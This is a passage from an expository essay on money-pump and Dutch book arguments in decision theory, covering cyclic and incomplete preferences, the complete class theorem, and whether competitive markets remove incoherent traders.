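In *Money Pump with Foresight* (2000), the philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz answered with a trader who has three rounds and repeats any offer that the drinker refuses. In the last round, the drinker will accept any swap, because each one gives them a cup they prefer. In the second round, a drinker who holds C can accept B and go on to A-minus, or refuse and end up with B. They prefer A-minus, so they accept. A drinker who still holds A will end up with B by accepting and with C by refusing, so they accept too. In the first round, accepting leads to A-minus and refusing leads to B, so they accept again. The drinker therefore makes all three swaps, even though they foresee that they will end up with A-minus.

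This argument fails if the drinker expects to choose wrongly after refusing the first offer. To decide on that offer, they have to predict what they would do after refusing it, but by their own reasoning refusing would already be a mistake. Someone who has just made one mistake might well expect to make another.

Gustafsson and Rabinowicz found a simpler pump that avoids this problem. The trader first offers to go away for one cent, which would leave the drinker with A-minus. If the drinker refuses, the trader offers B for A, and if they refuse that, C for A. Accepting any offer ends the trading. At the last offer, the drinker would take C. At the second, they would be choosing between B now and C later, so they would take B. At the first, they are choosing between A-minus now and B later, so they pay the cent. Backward induction always recommends a move that ends the trading, so the argument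 doesn't assume that the drinker would choose well after a mistake.

The drinker is paying for protection from their own later choices, and the price can be much higher than a cent. Suppose the drinker would still prefer each cup to the next one in the cycle if the preferred cup cost a cent more. The trader can start by asking for $1,000,000.02 to go away, and respond to each refusal by offering the next cup in the cycle for a cent less. The drinker prefers each offer to the one that would follow it, so they pay the $1,000,000.02 at once.

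### Sticking to a plan

The drinker could avoid all these losses by deciding at the start to refuse every offer and sticking to that decision. The philosopher Edward McClennen called this resolute choice. *Money Pump with Foresight* accepts that nobody can exploit a resolute chooser, but argues that rationality applies to actions one at a time and so doesn't require anyone to be resolute.

*Money-Pump Arguments* goes further and rejects resolute choice as a defense of cyclic preferences. In the simpler pump, a drinker who has refused the first two offers can still swap A for C, which they prefer. If they keep A, they act against their own preference. If making the plan changed what they prefer, they escaped by giving up their cyclic preferences, which is what the money-pump argument was meant to show they should do. Gustafsson sees no reason to value keeping to a past plan for its own sake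 once its purpose has gone. And if making the plan left them unable to accept the swap, they started with an option to bind themselves that the original problem did not include.

These are good objections to calling the resolute drinker rational, but the trader still has no way to collect the cent. A drinker with enough self-control can have cyclic preferences and lose nothing. To show that an agent with cyclic preferences can be exploited, we therefore need an assumption about how it chooses, as well as one about what it prefers.

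### Deciding one offer at a time

Rabinowicz (2014), in *Safeguards of a Disunified Mind*, argues that money pumps and Dutch books both assume the agent decides on each offer separately. Without that assumption, he argues, nobody can exploit an agent, however incoherent, that makes no mistakes in logic or arithmetic and would rather be better off than worse off. If such an agent compares whole packages of offers, it will notice that refusing everything beats accepting everything, and won't choose the losing package.

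The agent with credences of 0.3 in Ann, 0.3 in Bob and 0.5 in "Ann or Bob" loses 10 cents because it judges the three bets separately. If it considered them together, it would see the loss and turn down at least one. It could still take one or two of the bets without guaranteeing a loss. The only exception is an agent that misprices a logical truth, because a single bet can exploit it. But such an agent either does not recognize the logical truth or does not mind losing money.

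An agent with cyclic preferences may be unable to choose when it considers all the options together, since each option is worse than some other. The philosopher Isaac Levi thought that this was the real objection to cycles, and that money pumps added nothing to it. Rabinowicz replies that an agent may find one of three options worth choosing from the full set even though it would reject that option in some pairwise choice. It can then pick that option and stick with it. If the agent finds no option worth choosing, it does have Levi's problem, but only when it faces all three at once. A money pump never presents more than two outcomes at a time, so it can still get this agent to trade around the cycle.

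Levi also objected that the drinker in a money pump never chooses a dominated option. At the first offer, they can accept or refuse, but they can only predict what they will do later. Because they can't choose at any single moment to refuse every offer, Levi compared the loss to a tax on cyclic preferences and didn't consider it a sign of irrationality. Rabinowicz suggested changing the example so that the drinker could settle the whole series in advance but doesn't. Levi answered that the drinker's mistake would then be ignoring an available option. Rabinowicz found this too demanding, because nobody considers every combination of present and future choices.

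On this account, a money pump or Dutch book supports only the conditional advice that an agent should be coherent if it wants to make its decisions one at a time. This advice matters most for choices spread over time, because people leave later decisions for later. The classic Dutch book is a weaker practical argument than the money pump, because its bets are offered at the same moment and are easy to consider together. An agent that can plan ahead and keep to its plans also has less practical need of coherence than one that can't.

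### Preferences with gaps

An agent with cyclic preferences prefers to make each losing swap, while an agent with preferential gaps has no preference either way. Suppose someone owns a Fabergé egg with a dollar bill. They prefer this to the egg alone, but have no preference between a long-lost wedding album and either of them. The owner knows that a trader will offer the album for the egg and dollar, then the egg alone for the album. Each swap is permissible, but if the owner accepts both, they end up with the egg and without the dollar.

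But their preferences don't require them to accept either swap. The philosopher Elliott Thornley, who writes as EJT, proposes that such an owner can stay safe by never choosing an option that is strictly worse than one they have already turned down. An owner who has given up the egg and the dollar for the album will then refuse to trade the album for the egg alone. Refusing doesn't go against any preference, since they have none between the egg and the album.

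Thornley argues that the rule never makes an agent act against its preferences, as long as its strict preferences are transitive, it knows what offers are coming, and it can reason backward. Suppose the rule forced the agent to take Y although it preferred X. Then the rule must have excluded X for being worse than an option the agent turned down earlier. Y is worse than X, so by transitivity Y is also worse than that earlier option. Everything ahead was therefore worse than the earlier option, and an agent with foresight would have taken that option instead of going on.

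*Money-Pump Arguments* contains a stronger pump that makes the owner pay if they ignore past offers. Suppose the owner has the egg and two dollars, and the small sums involved never settle the choice between egg and album. The trader makes up to four offers, and accepting any of them ends the trading:

1. Pay one dollar and keep the egg and the other dollar.
2. Pay two dollars and keep the egg alone.
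3. Swap everything for the album and one dollar.
4. Swap everything for the album alone.

The owner might accept or refuse the fourth offer. Refusing the third could therefore leave them with the album alone, which is worse than the album and a dollar, and could not leave them with anything they prefer to that. So a cautious owner accepts the third offer. At the second, they would then be choosing between the egg alone and the album with a dollar, and might choose either. Refusing the first offer could therefore leave them with the egg alone, which is worse than the egg and a dollar, and could not leave them with anything they prefer to that. So they pay a dollar at the first offer, though they could have kept the egg and both dollars by refusing every offer.

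The argument depends on the assumption that only the options still available should affect a choice. Gustafsson defends this by treating a refused option as a sunk cost. Once the album with a dollar is gone, he argues, its having been better than the album alone gives the owner no reason to avoid the album alone. Under Thornley's rule, it does. An owner who follows that rule, and also never settles for anything worse than what they could still get later, will end up with either the egg and two dollars or the album and one dollar.

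The owner can avoid the loss just by following the rule, which never requires them to act against their preferences, even if Gustafsson is right that nothing obliges them to follow it. So incompleteness doesn't entail exploitability. It does make safety depend on memory, because an owner who forgets which offers they refused can't apply the rule.

Petersen (2023), in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, proves a more general result. Suppose an agent considers the plans that are acceptable now and picks any of them that was not strictly worse than another such plan available earlier. Its preferences will then never compel it to accept a sure loss, and it will never accept a sure loss or pass up a sure gain even when its preferences allow it to. This holds even when the agent is uncertain what will happen. Its preferences may be incomplete and even intransitive, as long as they contain no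 cycle of "at least as desirable" judgments that includes a strict preference.

A safe agent may still come to act as if its preferences were complete. Petersen likens it to a hungry and thirsty mule that can't compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water. Once the mule sets off toward the hay, an observer can predict where it will end up, but it was free to choose either at the start. Wentworth objects that this only moves the problem to the start, since from then on the agent behaves as if it had a complete ranking that fits its plan. They disagree about whether what the agent could have chosen matters more than what it will now do. The agent loses nothing in either case, so they don't need to settle this to decide whether it can be exploited.

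### Passing up sure gains

*Why Not Subagents?* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2023) argues that incomplete preferences are wasteful even if nobody exploits the agent who has them. In its example, two friends, John and David, share a pizza and switch toppings only if both prefer the new one. John's order of preference is pepperoni, mushroom, anchovy, and David's is anchovy, pepperoni, mushroom. As a pair, they prefer pepperoni to mushroom but have no preference between anchovy and either of the others.

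If John and David have mushroom and someone offers anchovy, John vetoes the trade. If they have anchovy and someone offers pepperoni, David vetoes it. So they may stay with mushroom even when two trades would have brought them pepperoni, which both prefer. Wentworth and Lorell suggest a contract made before any offers arrive. It sets a probability that John gives up his veto on the first kind of trade and a probability that David gives up his on the second. They can choose these probabilities so that the overall chance of anchovy stays the same and some of the chance of mushroom becomes a chance of pepperoni. The contract completes the pair's preferences, and both expect to gain from it. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that any system with gaps of this kind in its preferences has an incentive to fill them.

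Thornley replied that the waste comes from the veto rule, not from the gaps. Suppose instead that the pair never make a series of trades if another available series would be at least as good for both of them and better for one. If they can see that anchovy will lead to pepperoni, they will accept the anchovy. If they can't see it, they may miss the pepperoni, but only as someone who doesn't buy a lottery ticket may miss a prize. They won't know they lost anything, so the loss gives them no reason to change.

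Wentworth answered that real agents seldom know which trades are coming, so a rule that works on a short list of known offers shows little about them. Thornley extended the rule to uncertain offers. If accepting anchovy gives the agent a 50% chance of being offered pepperoni later, the agent can treat accepting anchovy as a lottery over anchovy and pepperoni, and compare that lottery with mushroom. If it has no preference between the two, neither choice is dominated.

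Filling a gap in its preferences doesn't always help a shortsighted agent. Thornley imagines one that has no preference between A and B. Half the time, choosing B leads to an improved version of A, and the other half, choosing A leads to an improved version of B. If the agent chooses A with probability p, it misses an improvement with probability 0.5p + 0.5(1 − p), which is 0.5 whatever p is. Committing it to A or to B wouldn't change that.

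Wentworth and Lorell are right that a shortsighted agent can do better on average if someone who knows which offers are common completes its preferences in advance. A designer might therefore have a reason to fill gaps in an agent's preferences, and natural selection might favor agents without them. But this claim is about average results in certain environments, and it doesn't show that every agent with gaps wastes something.

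### The complete class theorem

The complete class theorem comes closest to deriving expected utility from the avoidance of waste. It concerns policies, which specify what to do after each possible observation. Suppose there are finitely many possible states and each policy has a numerical utility in each state. A policy is dominated if another does at least as well in every state and better in at least one. According to the theorem, a policy is undominated exactly when it maximizes expected utility under some probability distribution that gives every state a positive probability.

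The walker's choice about the umbrella is a simple example in which there is nothing to observe before choosing. Taking the umbrella has utility 5 in any weather, while going without has utility 0 in rain and 10 in dry weather. Suppose the walker could also take a leaky poncho, with utility 2 in rain and 7 in dry weather. Neither of the other options beats the poncho in both kinds of weather, but tossing a coin to choose between them does, with average utilities of 2.5 and 7.5. No probability of rain makes the poncho the best choice. If the probability is 0.5, for example, the poncho has an expected utility of 4.5 and each of the others has 5. As in de Finetti's theorem, the probabilities in the proof come from a line, which here separates the available policies from those that would dominate the chosen one.

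The proof requires a number for each policy in each state, which an agent with incomplete preferences doesn't supply. Thornley therefore denied that the theorem shows such an agent is wasteful. Yudkowsky proposed using money pumps to supply the missing premises. A trader can charge an agent with cyclic preferences a penny for each swap. If the agent has no preference between two goods, it presumably won't object to swapping them, so the trader can swap them in whichever direction helps complete a pump. Yudkowsky said that adding these arguments to the complete class theorem produces at least one coherence theorem.

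Thornley replied that the pump rules out cycles, which is less than transitivity requires, and that an agent following his rule would object to some of the swaps. Yudkowsky then asked for a concrete example of an incoherent agent that acts in the world and doesn't follow dominated strategies. Without one, he thought, Thornley might as well point to a rock and say that nobody can exploit it because it wants nothing. Thornley answered that a rock is a bad example, since one can describe it as indifferent between everything, which would make its preferences complete. He offered an arbitrarily powerful agent that prefers A to A-minus but has a preferential gap between each of them and B. When Yudkowsky asked what this agent would do, Thornley asked him what he meant by "incoherent".

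The egg's owner is an example of the requested behavior. They may trade the egg and a dollar for the album, but will then refuse to trade the album for the egg alone, and they are happy to take any sure improvement. They violate completeness without following a dominated strategy. Yudkowsky's argument does work against agents that accept every swap they have no preference against, but that is an assumption about behavior that doesn't follow from the theorem. One participant in the discussion pointed out that an agent with incomplete preferences needs foresight and a special rule to avoid waste, and Thornley agreed. Complete preferences are not the only way to avoid waste, but they may therefore be an easier way, which could matter for predictions about AI.

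### Transitivity, independence and continuity

The earlier pumps don't work on a drinker who violates transitivity without a strict cycle. Suppose the drinker cares only about taste, and so is indifferent between one lump and two, and between two and three, but prefers three to one. *Money-Pump Arguments* offers this drinker gambles on which of three numbers a machine will draw:

| Gamble | Number 1 | Number 2 | Number 3 |
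|---|---|---|---|
| First | 3 lumps | 1 lump | 2 lumps |
| Second | 1 lump | 2 lumps | 3 lumps |
| Third | 2 lumps | 3 lumps | 1 lump |

If the machine draws 1, the first gamble turns out better than the second, and otherwise the drinker is indifferent between their outcomes. The first gamble is therefore at least as good whatever happens and sometimes better. In the same way, the second is better than the third, and the third is better than the first. This gives the drinker a cycle of strict preferences among the gambles, which the trader can exploit as before. To block this, the drinker would have to deny that a gamble is better when it is at least as good whatever happens and sometimes better.

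Violations of independence can also lead to a sure loss. In the version of Allais's problem with 100 tickets, many people prefer $2,500 on tickets 2 to 34 to $2,400 on tickets 1 to 34, when all other tickets pay nothing. Suppose someone with this preference holds the $2,500 gamble, but would swap it for a certain $2,400 if they learned that their ticket was one of the first 34. A trader offers to leave for one cent. If the person refuses, the trader will wait to learn whether the ticket is among the first 34 and, if it is, offer them the swap. The person knows that they would accept, so refusing the first offer would in effect give them the $2,400 gamble. They prefer the $2,500 gamble by more than a cent, so they pay. Whichever ticket comes up, they end up a cent poorer than if they had refused both offers. A resolute person would refuse both and lose nothing.

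This pump works only on people whose preference reverses when the shared outcome is added. Gustafsson covers the form of independence that expected utility theory needs by also assuming completeness, transitivity and a principle that a gamble becomes worse when one of its possible results becomes worse.

He doesn't claim to have a true money pump for continuity. Someone who would refuse any risk of death, however small, for a second candy bar will pay a fixed sum to remove a risk of one in a billion, or one in a trillion. The trader gets the money and almost never has to give anything in return. But the person gets a little extra safety, so the loss isn't certain.

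### Incoherent credences that escape the bookmaker

Brian Hedden described incoherent agents that avoid a sure loss because they turn credences into prices in an unusual way. They multiply the net result in each case by their credence in that case, then add the products. For an agent with credences of 0.6 in rain and 0.6 in no rain, a $1 ticket on rain at price x is worth 0.6(1 − x) − 0.6x. This is zero when x is 50 cents, so the agent will pay up to 50 cents for the ticket, and likewise for a ticket on no rain. The two tickets together cost at most $1 and always return $1.

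Some incoherent agents can still lose money when they use this calculation. The agent with credences in Ann, Bob and "Ann or Bob" will still have prices of 30, 30 and 50 cents if its credences in each statement and that statement's negation add up to 1. It will then still lose 10 cents if it bets on each statement separately.

Alexander Pruss, another philosopher, proposed a calculation that can protect this agent too. For a gamble with no negative payoffs, its value is the area under a curve that shows, for each amount of money, the agent's credence that the gamble will pay more than that amount:

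V = ∫₀^∞ P(payoff > y) dy

The agent values a $1 ticket on Ann at 30 cents, as before. Tickets on Ann and Bob together pay $1 if either wins, so it values the pair at 50 cents rather than 60. After paying 30 cents for the ticket on Ann, the agent will pay only 20 cents for the one on Bob. If it then sells a ticket on "Ann or Bob" for 50 cents, it neither gains nor loses money, whoever wins.

Pruss's method requires that an agent never be more confident in a statement than in something that follows from it. For example, the agent can't think rain more likely than rain or snow. If an agent meets this requirement, a set of holdings that pays less in every case always has a lower value for it. An agent that accepts a trade only if it doesn't lower the value of everything it holds can therefore never reach a sure loss by trading. But it has to consider its holdings as a whole, as Rabinowicz's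 argument would suggest, because the bookmaker could exploit it again if it priced each ticket separately.

### Coherent agents that lose anyway

The converse Dutch book theorem shows that one coherent person can't be made to suffer a sure loss through a finite number of bets made at one time. Without those limits, coherence doesn't guarantee that a sure loss can be avoided. A bookmaker can make a sure profit from two coherent people who disagree, as Christensen noted in 1991, or from one person whose opinions change, such as someone who expects to get drunk and overrate kebabs.

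Delia could foresee the trick and refuse the early bets. But Rabinowicz describes a reply by Brian Skyrms, in which the bookmaker offers the last bet whether or not she took the others. There is a 0.2 chance that at 10 p.m. she will pay 90 pence for a ticket that she now values at 70, so she already expects to lose 4 pence on average. The early bets are fair by her present credences, so they leave this average unchanged and only make the loss certain. If the bookmaker adds a penny for each bet she accepts, she does better on average by taking them, but she still loses a penny if she gets drunk and two pence if she doesn't. Her present credences may be reasonable, and she loses because she can't control what she will do later.

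An infinite series of bets can make a coherent agent lose money even if its opinions never change. For example, someone will toss a fair coin until it lands heads. The first bet loses $1 if heads first comes up on toss 1 and wins $3 if it first comes up on toss 2. The second loses $4 on toss 2 and wins $9 on toss 3, and the third loses $10 on toss 3 and wins $21 on toss 4. In each bet, the possible win is half as likely as the possible loss but a dollar more than twice its size, so the bet has a positive expected value. Each loss is also a dollar more than the previous bet's win, so an agent that accepts every bet loses $1 overall, whichever toss first lands heads.

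Suppose a fair coin is tossed until it lands heads, and an agent is offered an infinite series of bets, one for each toss. Each bet loses if heads first comes up on its own toss, wins if heads first comes up on the next toss, and is called off otherwise. Losing is twice as likely as winning, but the win is $1 more than twice the loss, so every bet is favorable. The first bet, which risks $1 to win $3, is worth 25 cents on average. But an agent that accepts all the bets will lose $1 overall, whichever toss first lands heads. If it is toss 3, for instance, the agent wins $9 on the second bet and loses $10 on the third. An agent that accepted only the first hundred bets would have a small chance of an enormous win, so no finite part of the series guarantees a loss.

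Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne examined puzzles of this kind in 2004 and concluded that Dutch book arguments have no force when the number of bets is infinite. An agent that could commit itself to stopping at some point would avoid exploitation, so the agent is exploitable because it cannot commit itself, not because it is incoherent.

Gustafsson defends money pumps against a similar case. A trader offers slightly more money each time, forever, but anyone who accepts every offer must return all the money and pay extra. An agent with foresight can't be rationally required to accept every offer, because if it were going to accept all the later ones, it should refuse the first. But wherever it stops, it could have had more by accepting one more offer. If passing up a sure gain were always a sign of irrationality, coherent agents would be irrational too. Gustafsson therefore relies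 only on the narrower charge that an agent paid for something it could have kept for free.

The table summarizes what each argument needs besides a violation of the axiom. All the money pumps assume that the agent knows the offers in advance and would give up some small amount to get what it prefers.

| Axiom violated | Extra assumptions needed | Does a sure loss follow? |
|---|---|---|
| Transitivity, with a strict cycle | The agent uses backward induction and decides each offer separately | Yes, but a resolute agent escapes |
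| Transitivity, without a strict cycle | As above, and the agent prefers a gamble that is never worse and sometimes better | Yes, but a resolute agent escapes |
| Completeness | The agent is cautious and ignores options it has already refused | Yes, but an agent that follows Thornley's or Petersen's rule escapes |
| Independence | Backward induction and separate decisions; the standard axiom also needs completeness, transitivity and a dominance principle | Yes, but a resolute agent escapes |
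| Continuity | The agent will pay a fixed amount for an arbitrarily small change in risk | No, only a loss that is almost sure |
| Laws of probability | Credences equal ticket prices, and the agent judges each bet separately | Yes, but some agents escape by valuing bets differently or together |

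## Whether markets remove incoherent traders

An exploitable agent loses only if someone makes the offers that exploit it. Financial markets are an obvious place to look for such offers, because many traders make a living from other people's mistakes. According to the market selection hypothesis, competition moves wealth toward traders who behave rationally, whatever their motives, until they own nearly all the wealth and set the prices.

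The hypothesis began as a defense of the textbook theory of the firm. Critics objected that managers lack the information and tools to maximize profits. Milton Friedman answered in 1953 that firms that happen to act like profit maximizers will prosper and expand while the rest lose resources, so economists can treat the survivors as maximizers. Armen Alchian had argued more carefully in 1950 that a firm survives by making a profit, which only requires it to be better than its actual competitors. In a race, he wrote, "the award goes to the relatively fastest, even if all the competitors loaf." Selection can't favor a behavior that no firm has tried, as Blume and Easley (2007) stress in *Market Competition and Selection*.

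They also describe a 1999 result by Prajit Dutta and Roy Radner, who studied firms with random profits. A firm that maximizes the expected value of its dividends pays out all reserves above some ceiling, so a long enough run of losses will eventually use up what it has kept. Firms that pay out less have a chance of lasting forever, so the survivors may include hardly any maximizers.

In the 1960s, Eugene Fama and Paul Cootner applied the argument to investors. Traders who forecast better should grow richer, so their forecasts should have more and more influence on prices. Blume and Easley (2006) note in *The Market Organism* that people often wrongly credit Friedman with this version.

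### Patience and accuracy

Alvaro Sandroni proved a version of the investors' argument in 2000. Blume and Easley extended it in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?* (2006). Both results concern complete markets, where traders can bet on every possible event.

Betting on a coin shows how the selection works. Each day someone tosses a fair coin, and traders can buy tickets that pay $1 on heads or $1 on tails. In Blume and Easley's version (*Market Selection and Asset Pricing*, 2008), each trader consumes a fixed share of their wealth and spends the rest on the two tickets in proportion to the probabilities they assign to heads and tails. This is the best policy for someone whose utility is the logarithm of consumption.

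Suppose one trader gives heads a probability of 0.5, another gives it 0.6, and each splits $100 between heads and tails tickets in proportion to their beliefs. Together they spend $110 on heads and $90 on tails, so a heads ticket costs 55 cents and a tails ticket 45. The price of heads is the average of their beliefs, weighted by wealth. Risk-neutral probabilities usually also reflect how much people need the money in each outcome, but this price doesn't, because total wealth is the same whichever way the coin lands.

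If the coin lands heads, the trader who believed 0.6 collects about $109 and the accurate trader about $91. If it lands tails, they collect about $89 and $111 respectively. The ratio of the mistaken trader's wealth to the accurate trader's therefore rises by 20% after heads and falls by 20% after tails. One head and one tail together multiply the ratio by 1.2 × 0.8 = 0.96, an average loss of about 2% per toss. After 226 tosses, the mistaken trader will typically have 1% as much wealth as the accurate trader.

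Blume and Easley summarize a trader's prospects in a survival index:

sᵢ = log βᵢ − Σₛ ρ(s) log(ρ(s)/ρᵢ(s))

Here βᵢ is trader i's discount factor, the weight they give to the next period's utility relative to this period's. ρ(s) is the true probability of state s, and ρᵢ(s) is the probability the trader assigns to it. The sum is the relative entropy, which measures how far the trader's beliefs are from the truth and is zero only if they match it. For the mistaken trader it is 0.5 log(0.5/0.6) + 0.5 log(0.5/0.4), or about 0.0204 with natural logarithms, which is the 2% loss per toss.

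A trader whose index is below someone else's vanishes, meaning their consumption approaches zero. Patience can make up for error, because patient traders consume less and reinvest more. If the accurate trader has a discount factor of 0.95, a mistaken trader with 0.97 will outlast them, and the price of heads will approach 60 cents. Attitudes to risk don't affect the index, as long as the economy's total consumption stays within fixed limits.

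Among equally patient traders in the coin market, wealth shares change exactly as the probabilities of hypotheses do under Bayes' rule. But wealth can't shift to a hypothesis that no trader holds. If one trader believes 0.6 and the other 0.3, the first is closer to the true probability of 0.5 and ends up with nearly all the wealth, so the price settles near 60 cents instead of 50. If they believe 0.6 and 0.4, their errors are equally large and neither vanishes. The price then keeps swinging between about 40 and 60 cents as runs of heads or tails shift wealth from one to the other.

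Markets can also remove traders who learn from the tosses. Blume and Easley show that among Bayesians who would all eventually discover the truth, those with more unknown quantities to estimate learn more slowly and vanish, though this takes a long time. With one extra quantity to estimate, a trader's relative wealth shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the number of periods, so a hundredfold decline takes about 10,000 periods.

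### What the losing trader did wrong

Both traders in the coin market are coherent. Blume and Easley assume that everyone satisfies Savage's axioms, and point out that these axioms don't restrict what a trader forecasts for the next period. The trader with a credence of 0.6 in heads has a credence of 0.4 in tails and never accepts a set of bets that is certain to lose.

This trader is certain that the share of heads will approach 60% over infinitely many tosses. They will therefore sell any claim to consumption in futures where the share approaches 50%, in return for more consumption in futures they consider possible. The accurate trader buys these claims, and both think the exchange is an excellent bargain. The mistaken trader loses because the share actually approaches 50%, and they have sold their claims to consumption in that future.

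An incoherent trader can outlast a coherent one. A third trader might have credences of 0.6 in heads and 0.6 in tails, and also divide their money in proportion to their credences. They would put half on each ticket, as the accurate trader does, so they would survive while the coherent trader who believes 0.6 is removed. They would lose money if someone sold them both tickets for 60 cents each, but the two prices add up to $1 from the first toss, before selection has removed anyone.

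Blume and Easley reach a similar conclusion about investment rules in general. A rational trader may use a rule that doesn't make wealth grow as fast as possible, and can then lose out to traders whose rules are inconsistent with rationality. The survival theorems are therefore weak evidence that markets remove incoherence. They describe selection for accuracy and patience, which depends on conditions that real markets often don't meet.

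### Markets in which mistaken traders survive

Completeness is one of those conditions. In an example by Blume and Easley, the only available investment doubles in value each period. One trader knows this, while another always expects it to triple. Their utility function makes them save more when they expect a higher return, so the accurate trader saves a quarter of their wealth each period and the optimist saves three eighths. Both earn the same return, so the ratio of the optimist's wealth to the accurate trader's grows by half each period. If they start with equal wealth, the accurate trader holds less than 3% of their combined wealth after nine periods.

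In a complete market, the accurate trader could sell the optimist tickets that pay only if the investment triples. Without such tickets, no one can bet against the optimist. The accurate trader then vanishes from the market because they preferred to consume more at the start, which isn't a mistake. Survival in a market is therefore a poor measure of how well someone has done by their own standards.

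Growth can have a similar effect even in complete markets. In 2006, Leonid Kogan, Stephen Ross, Jiang Wang and Mark Westerfield found that traders with incorrect beliefs can survive if the economy's total resources grow without limit. Blume and Easley give a simple version with utility functions of the form cᵟ/δ, where c is consumption, which adds δ times the growth rate to the survival index. Suppose the accurate trader in the coin market has δ = −1 and the mistaken trader has logarithmic utility (δ = 0). If they are equally patient and the economy grows by more than about 2% per period, the accurate trader vanishes. Because the accurate trader has a lower δ, they gain less from extra consumption in the future, when everyone is richer, so they consume more early on. Muraviev (2012), in *Market Selection with Learning and Catching Up with the Joneses*, likewise finds that less risk-averse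 traders survive in growing economies.

The best-known challenge to the hypothesis concerns noise traders, who treat irrelevant information as if it were useful. In 1990, Bradford De Long, Andrei Shleifer, Lawrence Summers and Robert Waldmann described how noise traders might earn more than rational investors. When noise traders' moods make an asset's price unpredictable, cautious investors will hold the asset only if it is cheap, because they may have to sell it after its price has fallen. Noise traders who are too optimistic hold more of the asset than others do, so they can earn a higher average return for bearing a risk that noise traders themselves create.

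Blume and Easley object that a high average return doesn't ensure survival. For example, a gambler who bets everything on each toss of a coin that lands heads 60% of the time has a high average return but is soon ruined.

De Long and his colleagues argued in 1991 that although each noise trader would probably fail, a lucky few would grow rich enough to give the group a rising share of all wealth. Blume and Easley reply that this requires infinitely many noise traders. If a million such gamblers each bet on their own coin, we would expect about one to remain after 27 rounds, and that one would eventually go broke too. The reply is correct about the long run, but the group can keep getting richer for the first twenty rounds, and a real market gains new gamblers in the meantime.

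*Darwinian Adverse Selection* (Kuhle, 2015) describes another way for irrational agents to outlast rational ones. In its model, travelers choose between a well-maintained ferry and a leaking one, and exactly one of the two sinks each time, usually the leaking one. All the rational travelers choose the better ferry, so they all drown the first time it sinks. Less careful travelers are on both ferries, so some of them always survive.

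This result also requires an unlimited number of travelers. If the better ferry sinks on one crossing in ten, the rational travelers will last ten crossings on average. A million others who each board it 90% of the time will typically last about forty.

All these models treat the true probabilities as fixed. Norman (2020), in *Market Selection with an Endogenous State*, considers markets in which beliefs affect events. In one example, two traders disagree about which of two outcomes is more likely, and whichever outcome the market as a whole expects has a probability of 0.6. A trader who gets ahead early moves the market's expectation toward their own belief, which helps make it true. Selection may favor either trader, depending on which outcome happens first.

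### Wealth, influence and the limits of arbitrage

Kogan and his colleagues showed that irrational traders can affect prices even if they lose their wealth, as Norman notes. Economists had generally assumed that traders who lost their wealth also lost their influence on prices.

Traders with little wealth can greatly affect the price of insurance against rare events. Suppose traders with 1% of the wealth in a market like the coin market believe a disaster has a probability of 1 in 10, while everyone else knows it is 1 in 10,000. Since the price is the average of traders' probabilities weighted by wealth, a ticket on the disaster will cost eleven times as much as it should.

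A trader can also survive even though their beliefs hardly ever affect prices. Blume and Easley's definition of survival includes a trader who repeatedly consumes a sizable share of the economy's resources, even if the fraction of time they do so shrinks toward zero.

Arbitrageurs can fail to correct a price even when they know it is wrong. In *The Limits of Arbitrage* (1997), Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny pointed out that textbook arbitrage requires no capital and involves no risk, whereas real arbitrageurs need capital and usually get it from other people. For example, a fund might pay $90 for a bond that is certain to pay $100 in a year, which guarantees a profit if the fund can hold the bond until then. If the price first falls to $80, the fund's investors may conclude that its manager is incompetent and withdraw their money. The fund then has to sell at a loss, which pushes the price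 down further.

This weakens the argument that arbitrage will quickly make prices coherent. It also means that selection can remove the wrong trader, since the manager who was right about the bond goes out of business before the price recovers.

### Why competition can stop a money pump

The losing traders discussed so far had coherent beliefs. In *Safety in Markets*, Laibson and Yariv (2007) proved that competition among traders often protects consumers whose preferences leave them open to a money pump.

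Laibson's lecture slides, *Behavioral Agents in General Equilibrium* (2018), describe a consumer who will receive 3 units of a good on day 1, 2 on day 2 and 1 on day 3. The consumer's utility from each day's consumption is its logarithm, and on any day they give each later day half as much weight as the current one. On day 1, they therefore weigh days 2 and 3 equally and wrongly expect to keep doing so, but on day 2 they will give that day twice as much weight as day 3.

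Suppose the consumer can deal with only one trader. On day 1, the trader offers a more even split of consumption between days 2 and 3, and keeps part of the total. The consumer finds the new plan just as good as the old one and accepts. On day 2, the consumer wants to consume more that day, so the trader offers to move some consumption back from day 3, and again keeps part. The consumer ends up with less on every day than if they had refused both offers.

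If many traders compete, they undercut one another until one unit on one day trades for one unit on another. The consumer still changes plans, but ends up with what they had at the start.

| Consumption on days 1, 2 and 3 | One trader | Competing traders |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 3, 2, 1 | 3, 2, 1 |
| After the first trade | 2.91, 1.46, 1.46 | 3, 1.5, 1.5 |
| After the second trade | 2.91, 1.84, 0.92 | 3, 2, 1 |

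In a competitive market, everyone trades at the same prices, so each trade exchanges things of equal market value. A consumer who always wants more will spend all their wealth, so what they finally consume is worth exactly as much as what they started with. A plan that gave them less consumption than they started with on some day, and no more on any other, would be worth less at those prices, so no series of trades can leave them with it.

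This works even if the consumer is irrational and can't predict their own behavior. The first step fails under a monopoly because no rival offers a better price, so the monopolist can charge whatever the consumer is willing to give up. An experimenter who is a subject's only trading partner is in the same position. Laibson's simplest illustration is someone who thinks that an apple will save their life. The mistake costs them nothing if they buy the apple at the market price. But if they think that only one farm's apples will work, and the farmer knows it, the farmer can take everything they have. In the three-day example, however, a consumer who foresees their own change of mind would escape even the monopolist.

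Selden and Wei (2015), in *Changing Tastes and Effective Consistency*, restate the theorem's conditions. Prices must be known in advance and stay fixed, and each day's consumption must contribute to utility separately. Without that separation, a consumer may throw wealth away even in a competitive market. In Laibson and Yariv's counterexample, the consumer cares on day 1 only about consumption on day 3, but knows that their preferences will be different on day 2. With suitable prices, if they had 4 units of wealth on day 2 instead of 2, they would buy more for that day and consume 1.5 units on day 3 instead of 2. They would therefore rather throw away the extra wealth on day 1, even though no one is exploiting them.

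The protection can also fail when trades carry fees. In an earlier version of the paper, Yariv and Laibson (2004) concluded that when trading is costly, Dutch books are plausible only if people misjudge their own future behavior. The consumer in the three-day example would pay one fee to even out days 2 and 3 and another to undo the change, ending up with the original plan minus two fees. The consumer would refuse the first trade if they expected to reverse it.

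These results weaken the selection-first view in markets, where exploitation seemed most likely to remove incoherent agents. Laibson notes that economists use money pumps to argue that people with unusual preferences will go bankrupt, or that such people must be rare because we seldom see anyone pumped. Neither conclusion follows if traders compete. In the model of wealth shares, competition among exploiters pushes an incoherent agent's loss per encounter toward zero, so the agent gains little by paying to become coherent.

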